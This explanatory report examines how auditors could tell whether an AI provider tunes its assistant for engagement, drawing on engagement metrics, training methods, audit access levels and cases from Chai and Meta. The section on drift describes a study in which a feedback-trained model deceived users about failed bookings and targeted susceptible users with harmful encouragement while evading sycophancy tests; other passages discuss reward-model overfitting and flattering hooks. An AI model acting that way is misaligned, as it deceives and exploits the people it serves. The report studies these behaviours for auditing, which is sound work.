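# How outsiders could detect a provider tuning its AI assistant toward engagement

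## What engagement tuning is and where it can happen

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers people's requests in ordinary language. Engagement tuning means choosing an assistant's training, settings or features because they increase how much or how often people use it. Use can also rise because of plain helpfulness, when the assistant serves people's purposes better. The two can look alike from outside because providers publish their user numbers but not their reasons for most design choices.

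OpenAI's usage figures for ChatGPT show how hard it can be to tell engagement tuning from helpfulness. Six months after signing up, people send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for nearly twice as many kinds of work, the Chinese outlet TechWeb reported in *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). The wider range of tasks is slight evidence of helpfulness, because people who learn what a tool can do find more uses for it. But a product that kept suggesting new things to try would produce the same numbers. Neither number measures endorsed value, which is how much users think, on reflection, their use was worth to them.

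### What a provider stands to gain

More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company earns money from subscriptions, sales to businesses, developers who pay by usage and, since February 2026, advertising. Subscriptions give a provider reason to care about return visits, because people cancel services they have stopped using. They give it less reason to want long sessions, because each extra message adds to computing costs while the fee stays the same. Usage-based pricing creates a stronger incentive for engagement. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that, together with retention targets, it rewards continued interaction even when less would serve the user better.

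Advertising ties revenue more closely to engagement. By October 2026 ChatGPT carried ads in 83 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In most campaigns, advertisers now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases, and pay-per-click pricing makes revenue depend on what users do, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. Ad revenue is still modest. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports a $3 billion annualized rate for the days after Cyber Monday, a spike that may not last, compared with about $35 billion of projected revenue for the whole year.

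Anthropic, the maker of Claude, explains in *Claude is a space to think* that it objects to ads partly because they create an incentive to keep people using a product longer and bring them back. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI set out its plans for ads and promised not to optimise for time spent. The incentive makes engagement tuning plausible, but it isn't evidence that any has happened.

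### How providers measure engagement

Messages per session is the number of messages a user sends in one visit, which ends after a period of inactivity whose length the provider chooses. Time spent is minutes of active use. Daily users is the number of accounts with any activity on a given day. Retention is the share of users who come back within a set time, such as a day or a week.

Messages per session and retention can move in opposite directions. An assistant that needs three corrections to get a tax question right will have more messages per session than one that gets it right the first time, but may well have lower retention.

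Meta's researchers have published exact definitions of two further measures. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and they scored each version on engagement breadth and engagement depth:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar{Y}_i \qquad\qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

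Here $\bar{Y}_i$ is the share of periods in the test (such as days) in which user $i$ engaged at all, $S_i$ is that user's total engagement, and $A_i$ is 1 if the user engaged at least once and 0 otherwise. Breadth rises when people engage more often, and depth rises when those who engage do more.

Depth counts only the people who used the assistant, so a version that brings occasional users back for a message or two can raise breadth while lowering depth. Both measures are also averages. An 18% rise in depth could mean that everyone chats 18% more, or that a tenth of users, who started level with the rest, now chat almost three times as much while nobody else changes. The second pattern would suggest that some users are susceptible, meaning that their use responds unusually strongly to flattery, emotional appeals or engagement hooks. An engagement hook is something the assistant says that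 prolongs a conversation or invites a return without serving the user's request.

Return visits take days or weeks to observe, so engineers look for earlier signals that predict them. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) studies a recommender system, the kind of software that chooses what appears in a feed, and sets three conditions for a good signal. It must correlate with later return, appear during the session or soon after, and still predict return after controlling for related signals. Several shallow signals looked promising, but their association with return turned negative after controlling for how many items users had seen. Saves and deeper browsing still predicted return. A provider that wants people back next week may therefore reward something that few outsiders would recognise as an engagement measure.

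### From the first training run to the user's screen

Building an assistant starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. A provider could favour engagement even at this stage, for instance by giving role-play forums extra weight because earlier models trained on more of their text had kept users longer. This would be a crude method, since the network goes through several more rounds of training before anyone uses it.

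OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes those rounds. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes first, the network learns to imitate good answers that people or older models have written. If many of those answers end with an offer to continue, the assistant's answers will too. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the network writes replies to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. OpenAI combines reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among others. If a provider added a signal for the chance that the user writes back, training would begin to favour replies that keep people writing.

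Meta came close to that. Its main reward came from a preference model. Annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and the model learned to score the winner above the loser by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected replies, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Nothing in the formula is specific to engagement. A provider that asked annotators which reply was more accurate would use the same one, so an outsider who learns only that a company trains on human preferences has learned very little.

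Nie and colleagues also trained classifiers on live traffic, including p(continue), the probability that a user sends another message within ten minutes. They found these classifiers too easy to game when used directly as rewards. For example, people often give a thumbs-up while saying goodbye, so a model trained to maximize thumbs-up learns to flatter. Instead, they used p(continue) to help choose which sampled replies went back into the fine-tuning data. People come to these characters largely for entertainment and company, so the same methods would need to be judged differently in a general assistant.

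A reward can increase engagement without being labeled an engagement reward. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) tested ways to raise a model's predicted user retention. Rewarding the prediction directly achieved less than half the gain of rewarding a blend of conversational signals. Rewarding only agreement with the user achieved 95% of the blend's gain. Most of these results are based on predicted retention, and only a small part of the work measured real users, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. The finding that matters for detection is that agreeable answers may bring users back.

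A provider can choose among candidate versions with an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Suppose two candidates tie on everything except that users of the second sent 4% more messages that week, and the provider ships the second. It has then selected for engagement without training for it, and the effect of such choices adds up over a year. Meta selected for engagement openly, in week-long tests that typically gave each version 10% of traffic. Seven of the eight versions it deployed after launch beat their baseline, by as much as 8.8% in engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth.

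A provider can tune its assistant toward engagement more quickly through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation and the user does not see. One line telling the assistant to end each reply with a question would be enough. OpenAI changed the system prompt in April 2025 to tone down an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model, before it had finished restoring the older version.

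Engagement tuning can also happen in the product features around the model. Memory lets an assistant ask how yesterday's job interview went. Suggested follow-ups let the user ask another question with one tap, and notifications can reach someone who wasn't thinking about the app. All of these features have honest uses, so it is hard to tell from their presence alone whether a provider is using them to raise engagement. Meta's characters could add pictures that users hadn't asked for. Nie and colleagues call this the primary engagement driver of the version that introduced it, and that version raised breadth by a further 2.1%.

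### What shows in the text

Fine-tuning, reward signals and the choice among versions all determine which model people talk to, so their effects appear in the replies, which anyone can collect. A system prompt also affects replies, but mainly in the provider's own app, because developers who use the model through its programming interface (API) normally supply their own instructions. If a habit appears in the app but not through the API, it probably comes from the prompt or other software around the model. Memory affects replies only for accounts with a history, so a tester using a new account will miss its effects. Suggested follow-ups appear next to the reply, and notifications don't change it.

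Meta's records show how ambiguous the traces can be. Over fifteen versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and emoji use rose steeply until Meta reduced it. Average reply length stayed between roughly 50 and 65 tokens (word fragments), so an auditor who only counted words would have missed these changes. Other changes would also be expected from tuning for helpfulness alone. Preachy replies and needless refusals became rarer, and breaches of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between the second and eighth versions.

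A trace can also come from something other than the reward. The team stripped emojis from replies before scoring so that the reward could not favour them, but the average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the model copied the style of earlier turns. The team also monitored length, formatting and stock phrases to stop training from exaggerating them, which is sensible engineering but removes some of the signs an outsider would look for.

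### Intention, optimisation and effect

Accusations that a provider tunes for engagement tend to conflate what its staff intended, what training and selection optimised, and how the result affected users. These differed in Meta's twelfth version. The team pushed hard for more engagement, and on user traffic a reward model scored the new replies above the old ones 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. Yet engagement breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had overfitted to the reward model, raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure.

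A company might reward agreeable answers because it sincerely believes that satisfied users are well served, never look at retention data, and still end up with an assistant that draws people back for reasons they would not endorse. By the definition above, this is not engagement tuning, because how much people used the assistant played no part in the company's choice. A company that keeps whichever version raises the weekly return rate is tuning for engagement, even if all its employees regard return visits as the best available measure of helpfulness, as many of them probably do.

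Memos and testimony are evidence about what the provider intended. Reward definitions and launch criteria are evidence about what it optimised for, and the assistant's replies are less direct evidence of the same thing. Finding out how users were affected requires following them over time, and the provider itself may not know. Anderson and colleagues point out that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later helped with the problem that prompted it.

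### What outsiders can get to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) distinguishes several forms of access. Black-box access lets an auditor only query a system and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, and white-box access gives the auditor full access to the model, including the ability to retrain it. Separately, outside-the-box access covers documentation, code, data, deployment details and the findings of internal evaluations.

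*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) merges these into a three-level scale on which model access and information grow together. This scale suits tests for dangerous capabilities better than tests for engagement tuning. An outsider would learn little from a network's weights about why a company preferred it to another candidate, but might learn the reason from a two-page launch memo with the A/B results attached.

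| Access | What an outsider can examine | What it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use and public documents | Replies, suggested follow-ups, notifications, published policies and research | Optimisation, indirectly; stated intention |
| Scripted queries | Replies to identical messages across versions, dates, or app and API | Optimisation, indirectly |
| Users' own records and repeated surveys | Real conversations, times of use, later judgements of value | Effect |
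| Technical information from the provider | System prompts, reward definitions, version histories, logs | Optimisation |
| Internal experiment and decision records | A/B results, launch memos, messages, staff interviews | Intention and optimisation; effect where the provider measured it |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists many of the items in the lower rows and grades audits by how much confidence they can support. Its scheme covers safety and security and includes addiction to AI among the risks auditors should examine. An audit at the lowest of its four levels, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, takes weeks to a few months and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, and the auditors largely accept the company's own account. At the next level, auditors spend months reading decision records, interviewing staff and rerunning a sample of internal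 evaluations, for around $1 million or more. They could catch cherry-picked results or a gap between policy and practice in the areas they sampled, provided the company was not actively deceiving them. Checking whether a provider decides what to launch based on usage would require at least this second level.

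## Why heavy use alone does not prove engagement tuning

Most outsiders will never read a launch memo, but they can often find out how much people use an assistant. Rising use is weak evidence of engagement tuning, because use can rise when a product gets better, harder to stop using, or even worse.

Use can rise because a product has accidentally become worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test on Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and the ads looked better by comparison. Nobody had tuned Bing for engagement. The team decided to judge future changes mainly by sessions per user. It also wanted fewer queries per task, provided people still finished the task, since a short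 session can mean someone gave up.

### A user with an impulsive and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a mathematical model of when more use means more value. The model is about feeds of posts and videos, but it also applies to an assistant if we treat each item as one exchange (a message and its reply).

The user in the model has two selves. The reflective self cares about the long run, and Kleinberg and colleagues take its preferences to be what the person really wants. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, knowing roughly how much time the visit will waste. Once the visit starts, the impulsive self reacts first. If an exchange appeals to it, the user carries on automatically, and the reflective self can decide to leave only when the impulsive self has lost interest.

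The outcome depends on four quantities. An exchange has an average value of $\bar v$ while the user still has something to gain, and whatever else the user could do with that time has a value of $W$. After each exchange, there is a probability $q$ that the user's reflective self still has something to gain from continuing, and a probability $p$ that the impulsive self wants another exchange regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ moreishness, after the British word for snacks that are hard to stop eating.

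A visit therefore has a useful part, which lasts $1/(1-q)$ exchanges on average and brings a net gain of $\bar v - W$ each time. Impulse then adds $p/(1-p)$ exchanges on average, each of which costs the user $W$. For someone who opens the app, the expected net value $S$ and the expected length $T$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

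If $\mathbb{E}[S]$ would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero.

The provider observes session length, $T$, but not what the visit is worth to the user, $S$. With $\bar v = 3$, $W = 1$, $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0$, visits last two exchanges and are worth 4. If the assistant learns to help with more of each job, raising $q$ to 0.8, visits last five exchanges and are worth 10. If $q$ instead stays at 0.5 and the provider adds a teaser to every reply, raising $p$ to 0.75, visits also last five exchanges but are worth only 1. The paper's central result is that nobody can tell from session length whether users have gained or lost without knowing $p$, $q$ and $\bar v$.

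With still more teasers, $p$ reaches 0.8, visits last six exchanges, and their value to the user is zero. If $p$ rises any further, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the version with the longest sessions always gives the user zero value. The platform would see use grow steadily until the user suddenly left.

Real changes seldom affect only one quantity. A warmer assistant may be both more pleasant to talk to and harder to leave. If each exchange is worth $3 + 2p$, the value of a visit rises from 4 to a peak of 5 at $p = 0.5$, when visits last three exchanges, then falls to zero near $p = 0.88$, when they last about nine and a half. Session length rises smoothly throughout, with no kink where users start to lose.

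Kleinberg and colleagues show that even when users don't act on impulse, the version with the longest sessions can fall short because it offers less value per item over a longer stretch, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would do. In the original example, two exchanges deliver a total of 6 and leave a net value of 4. An assistant that spreads the same 6 over five exchanges leaves a net value of 1. Maximising use does little harm, though, when nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable. A file converter probably meets those conditions, but a general assistant that people also turn to for company probably doesn't.

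Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users to rate each visit and comparing the ratings with its length. In the version with teasers, a three-exchange visit is worth about 2.2 on average and a ten-exchange visit about −1.5, because impulse accounts for most very long visits. In the version that helps with more of each job, a ten-exchange visit is worth 20. Average length is the same in both versions, but long visits get poor ratings in the version with teasers and excellent ratings in the other.

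The model fits assistants imperfectly. A feed keeps supplying items, whereas an assistant waits for the user to type, which gives the reflective self a chance to step in. Suggested follow-ups reduce that chance. In an extension of the model to menus, any option can trigger the impulsive self, so if three suggestions each have a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 49%. The model also leaves out habit, because it assumes that users' tastes are fixed and so cannot describe someone whose need for the assistant grows with use.

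### Two versions with the same retention

So far we have assumed that users decide on reflection whether to make each visit, but hooks can also prompt them to return. For example, an assistant might promise to reveal something tomorrow, or the app might send a notification.

Suppose a provider gives an old version of its assistant and two new ones to separate groups of 1,000 people. One new version, the "useful" version, solves more problems than the old one. The other, the "hook" version, is no more capable than the old one, but it ends conversations by teasing something it could show the user next time. The figures below are made up.

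| Measure | Old version | Useful version | Hook version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who return within a week | 400 | 460 | 460 |
| Returning users who later judge their use worthwhile | 300 (75%) | 354 (77%) | 306 (67%) |
| Tasks attempted | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tasks solved | 700 | 800 | 700 |
| Total minutes of use | 7,000 | 6,400 | 9,100 |
| Minutes per solved task | 10 | 8 | 13 |

Both new versions have a retention of 46%, so collecting more retention data would not tell them apart. They differ in endorsed value. Each version brought back 60 people who would otherwise have stayed away. Of those 60, 54 are glad they returned in the useful version, compared with only 6 in the hook version. But across all returning users the gap is only about ten percentage points, because each version also has 400 users who would have come back anyway. A survey of 100 returning users per version would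 miss a gap of that size more often than not.

Task completion also separates the two new versions, but it doesn't distinguish the hook version from the old one, since both solve 700 tasks. An auditor who tracked only completion would conclude that the teasers did no harm. Their effect is visible in the minutes spent per solved task. This measure suits requests with a recognisable end, but it would mislead when people value the time itself, such as when they practise French or write a story for fun.

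### Three explanations for rising use

Use of an AI assistant can rise because the provider has tuned it for engagement, because it is helpful, or because of unintended drift. Arguments about AI companies tend to offer only the first two explanations. In unintended drift, a provider trains on users' approval and gets behaviour that brings people back, though no one chose it for that reason. Anderson and colleagues explain that such drift is likely because benefits such as less regret or progress towards a goal arrive late and are hard to measure, so training relies on immediate signals, which are plentiful.

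In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced an extreme form of drift in simulation. They had simulated users rate replies from a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and repeatedly retrained the model on the ratings. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and telling others that failed bookings had gone through.

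The researchers then made only 2% of the users in therapy-style conversations susceptible. Background descriptions implied that these users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and that the rest could make their own decisions. The model learned to pick up these cues, and it gave harmful encouragement to the susceptible users while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (unearned agreement), the retrained models often looked no worse than before.

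These experiments rewarded approval rather than use, so they don't show whether such drift would raise retention. They do show that a model can learn to target susceptible people without anyone planning it. An outsider who finds targeting in a real assistant therefore has good evidence that the assistant isn't simply being helpful, but much weaker evidence about what the provider intended.

Drift becomes tuning when the provider keeps a change because it increased use. All three explanations can be partly true at once, since a single release may fix real faults, make the assistant more flattering, and add a notification designed to bring users back.

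### What each explanation predicts

Intelligence analysts face a similar problem when several explanations fit the same reports. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of methods Heuer first wrote up for CIA analysts, describes one approach in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. Analysts draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then delete any evidence that does not help tell the hypotheses apart. For AI assistants, such a table might look like this.

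| Observation | Deliberate engagement tuning | Unintended drift | Plain helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use rises while endorsed value falls | Likely | Likely where people approve of things they later regret | Unlikely, unless the mix of users has changed |
| Conversations lengthen after the task is done | Likely, since extra messages count as use | Possible, if users reward chatty endings | Unlikely outside learning and leisure |
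| Hooks fall mostly on susceptible users | Likely if training or selection responds to their extra use | Likely if their approval is easier to win | Unlikely |
| The assistant gives users a reason to stay when they say goodbye | Likely | Less likely, since a warm farewell also wins approval | Unlikely |
| The assistant sends users elsewhere when that would serve them better | Rare | Varies with whether users like being sent away | Common |
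| Behaviour changes when commercial incentives change | More likely than chance | About as likely as chance | About as likely as chance |
| Users want limits on their own use | Likely | Likely | Less likely, though people also ration things they value |

Several rows are evidence against plain helpfulness but only weak evidence of intention. The goodbye row is better for distinguishing tuning from drift. Training on approval should produce pleasant farewells, while training on continued use should produce farewells that give users reasons to stay. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model may have learned clingy endings from fiction or role-play in its training data.

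Timing can also be evidence of intention, but it is easy to overrate. A provider that updates its assistant every two weeks will always have an update within two weeks of any change in its advertising. Timing becomes meaningful evidence when the assistant's behaviour had been stable for months and then changed only in the markets where ads began.

Economists have measured self-control problems in social media use, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at how people respond to tools that help with these problems. If more users choose to add breaks as a platform optimises for engagement, the extra engagement is probably leaving them worse off in some way. If people often leave right after a suggested break, they were probably staying on impulse. Researchers can also ask users how long they meant to stay. In the teaser example, users would have wanted two exchanges and had five. Minimising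 the gap between intended and actual use would be a poor goal for a provider, though, because someone who never opens the app has no gap.

### How much an observation should count

The likelihood ratio expresses how well an observation separates two explanations:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence $E$ if explanation $H_1$ is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if $H_2$ is true. Multiplying the earlier odds of $H_1$ against $H_2$ by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 6 makes the odds six times as high.

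Any assistant that is doing well will show a rise in weekly users. If the probability of a rise is 0.9 under all three explanations, every likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, and the odds don't change. A bigger rise doesn't change them either, unless it is more probable under one explanation than another. So a press report that use has doubled adds nothing to the case for engagement tuning or the case for helpfulness.

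Suppose an auditor initially gives deliberate tuning a 20% chance and drift and plain helpfulness 40% each, then finds that conversations have begun to continue after tasks are finished. Suppose also that the probability of this change is 60% under tuning, 40% under drift and 10% under plain helpfulness. Multiplying each starting chance by the matching probability and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives 37.5% for tuning, 50% for drift and 12.5% for helpfulness. The auditor should now doubt that helpfulness is the full explanation, but should still think drift more likely than tuning. Finding no such change would also have been informative, because it would have lowered the chance of tuning to about 12%.

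The probabilities are judgements, and two careful people may differ on them by a factor of two or three. Writing them down at least shows where they disagree. Counting the same habit twice is a worse error. If the auditor also notes that more replies end in a question, and treats this as separate evidence of equal strength, the probability assigned to helpfulness drops from 12.5% to about 3%. But the closing questions may have made the conversations longer, in which case the second observation adds much less evidence than the calculation assumes.

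### Whether reflective judgements are truer than choices

Several rows of the table rely on endorsed value, and a sceptic can ask why a later verdict should overrule what someone chose at the time. People may report what they think they ought to have enjoyed. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) includes an example that could support the sceptic. One of its authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first DVD from Netflix and returned it four months later, unwatched. The order may have reflected what this person really valued or the kind of person they wanted to be.

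Anwar and colleagues allow for ratings that partly reflect an item's immediate appeal. In their model, each item has an enrichment $u$, its inherent value to the user, and a temptation $v$, its immediate appeal. People choose by the score $\lambda_C u + (1-\lambda_C)v$ and rate by the score $\lambda_F u + (1-\lambda_F)v$, where each $\lambda$ is the weight on enrichment. The model requires only that $\lambda_F > \lambda_C$, meaning that people give enrichment more weight when they rate than when they choose.

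That inequality is enough for ratings to separate two assistants that people choose equally often. Let $\lambda_C$ be 0.4 and $\lambda_F$ be 0.7. An assistant with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 3 has a choice score of 5, and so does one with an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 7, but their rating scores are 6.5 and 3.5. If the two weights were equal, the ratings would add no information beyond the choices. The sceptic is right to raise this possibility, because Anwar and colleagues support the inequality with psychological theory and do not measure it in their users.

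A researcher doesn't need to know whether people's choices or their later judgements are right, only whether a change in the assistant made the two diverge. If people feel guilty about idle chat and rate it a point lower for both versions of the assistant, the guilt cancels out of the comparison. A wish to limit one's own use is itself a choice, so the evidence doesn't rest only on what people say. Laboratory work that separates wanting something from liking it gives another reason to expect choices and later judgements to diverge.

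The timing of the question also matters. Anderson and colleagues give the example of an athlete who suffers through a workout and is proud of it afterwards. Similarly, a user might rate a hard conversation about debt poorly on the day and well a month later. Anderson and colleagues also warn against paternalism and want users to be able to overrule an assistant that pushes back. Endorsed value is consistent with this because users decide for themselves what was worthwhile.

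A more serious weakness of the measure is that the assistant can influence it. A flattering assistant may convince people that their time was well spent, so steady ratings do not rule out engagement tuning. Ratings may also be too insensitive to register a change. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and found that changes to ranking seldom move satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect. A fall in endorsed value is therefore stronger evidence for engagement tuning than the absence of a fall is against it.

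### Whether follow-up questions are hooks

Ending replies with questions is one of the easiest chatbot habits to notice. It is a reasonable cause for suspicion but weak evidence of engagement tuning. One person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, said that every chat ends with a series of questions and took this to be a technique borrowed from social media.

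A good question can save time. Someone who asks for a contract template will get a better one if the assistant first asks which country's law applies. Questions can also help users think through a problem. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that when someone asks whether to leave a partner, ChatGPT should ask questions and help the person weigh the decision instead of giving an answer.

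Suppose helpful assistants end 60% of their replies with a question and assistants tuned for engagement end 80% that way. One such ending has a likelihood ratio of only 1.33 in favor of tuning. Twenty of them from the same assistant aren't strong evidence either, because their ratios can't simply be multiplied when they all reflect one habit that the auditor has already seen.

How the question helps the user is more telling. If the final answer would be worse without it, the question served the request. If the user has said that the job is done and the assistant asks about something new, the question is much more likely to be meant to prolong the conversation. *Engagement-Optimized Care* argues that conversations between people have natural stopping points, and that clinical care leaves time between sessions for patients to practise coping on their own. A question asked after such a point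 needs a stronger justification than one asked before the answer. Some helpful questions will still fail this test, such as asking a person in distress whether they have somewhere safe to sleep, so someone has to read the conversations.

### Whether return visits measure usefulness

OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return to ChatGPT daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find it useful. It also says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. These statements are consistent because people can return regularly to a service that helps them quickly, as clients do to a good accountant. Kohavi and colleagues had already reached much the same view about search, reasoning that satisfied users visit more often.

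Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, put the idea into a model of when people open an app. Each earlier visit makes the next one more likely, in two ways:

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\left(a_1\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1(t-t')} + a_2\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2(t-t')}\right)$$

Here $\lambda(t)$ is the rate at which the user opens the app at time $t$, $\mu$ is the rate without influence from earlier visits, and $t'$ runs over the times of those visits. The impulsive pull of a visit has strength $a_1$ and fades at rate $\beta_1$. The pull of its usefulness has strength $a_2$ and fades at rate $\beta_2$, which Agarwal and colleagues assume is slower. Both strengths depend on what the user saw during that visit.

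If the impulsive pull halved every three hours and the useful pull every ten days, then after one day less than half a percent of the impulsive pull would remain, along with 93% of the useful pull. A return the next week would then be a fairly good sign of usefulness, and a return the same afternoon a poor one. The timing matters in practice because Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a classifier at Meta to predict returns within six hours.

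Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the two pulls can be recovered from records of visits and what people saw. But they tested the method only on synthetic data. They also exclude long-term addictive use, where return visits would be most misleading because someone may keep coming back whatever the last visit was like.

Evidence from older platforms gives some support to the idea that poor quality eventually drives people away. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook removed several quality signals from the feed ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted sensational videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and rose within three months. A company that relied on one-week or two-week tests would have got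 both decisions wrong.

Other evidence presented at the same workshop points the other way. Several platforms had kept some users on feeds that were closer to chronological order, and these users spent less time on the platform and returned less often, for months or years. Ranking by predicted engagement therefore raised retention over the long term. The retention figures don't show whether users found the engagement-ranked feeds more valuable or just hard to stop using.

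Even in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, where the reflective self controls every return, coming back proves only that a visit is worth more than the alternative. The user kept coming because a visit with teasers was still worth 1, although the same visit had been worth 4 before the teasers. Retention can therefore show that an assistant is better than nothing, but not whether it has become worse.

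Counting the users who leave can reveal some of that loss, because people differ in what else they could do with their time. In the example, the original assistant keeps everyone whose alternative is worth up to 3 per exchange, while the version with teasers keeps only those whose alternative is worth up to 1.2. Busy people leave first and those who remain talk for longer, so average use per active user can rise while the number of active users falls. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend watching for this pattern. It will be weaker for an assistant that holds years of someone's saved conversations, because people may stay just to keep them.

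## What provider documents and insiders have revealed

In a few cases, outsiders know what a provider was trying to increase, because it published its methods or its employees talked to reporters. A useful outside test should catch these cases, so it matters what each provider changed and how much of the change users could have seen.

### Chai's chatbots

Chai Research runs an app in which people chat with bots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made its bots more engaging to raise retention. The product is entertainment and its models were very small by today's standards, but few companies have been so open about their aim.

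The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels. Chai also had 50 million partial conversations from the app, with a record of what each user did next. A much smaller network learned from these to predict whether a reply would engage the user. The chatbot then wrote four replies to every message, and the app showed the one the small network scored highest.

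All the tuning was in the scoring network and the software that picked the reply, so an auditor who compared the chatbot's own weights with those of the untuned version would have found no difference.

The team tried several definitions of an engaging reply. Under one, a reply was good if the user wrote back. Under another, it was good if the user did not press the button for a different reply. A combined version required both. In a thirty-day A/B test, the team gave each version to a separate group of new users and compared it with the same chatbot without any scoring.

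| What the scoring network predicted | Conversation length | Requests for another reply | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The network trained to keep conversations going lengthened them more than the others did, but it raised retention the least, by 12.1%. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 percentage points either way, so the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real, but the gap between 24.7% and 30.3% may not be. An auditor who treated long conversations as the warning sign would have flagged this network and passed the one that raised retention by 24.7%, about twice as much.

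Chai's second version was engagement tuning, because Chai chose the label to raise retention. It is hard to fault Chai for it, though, because people usually ask for another reply when the first was bad, and a bot that avoids such replies is better by most standards. An outsider reading the replies would have seen only an improvement.

Star ratings gave a similar result. Networks trained to predict at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 9% and 10% respectively, while a network trained to predict the top rating of four stars had no clear effect. More than four-fifths of ratings were already four stars, so avoiding bad replies mattered more than producing excellent ones. Conversations also became 3% shorter when the team delayed replies by one second, so a provider could raise engagement by buying faster servers, without changing what the assistant says.

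The paper is rough in places, but its main comparison is clear enough to use. It still has an "X%" in place of some results, and its abstract pairs the 30% gain in retention with a 70% gain in conversation length, although conversations grew by only 16.8% in the test that produced the retention figure. Chai's measures also changed. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) warned that retention may not match what a company cares about and added average time spent per visiting user as a measure.

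### A heart emoji as a reward

Meta has used a related method on Meta AI, its general assistant. Users can attach a heart to a reply, though only about one reply in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared users' feedback on their first day with whether they were still active in the second week. When the share of replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

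The team chose hearts as its reward signal partly because of this link with retention, but the link is only a correlation. People who already enjoy an assistant may both give more hearts and return more often, in which case getting more hearts would not make people return more often.

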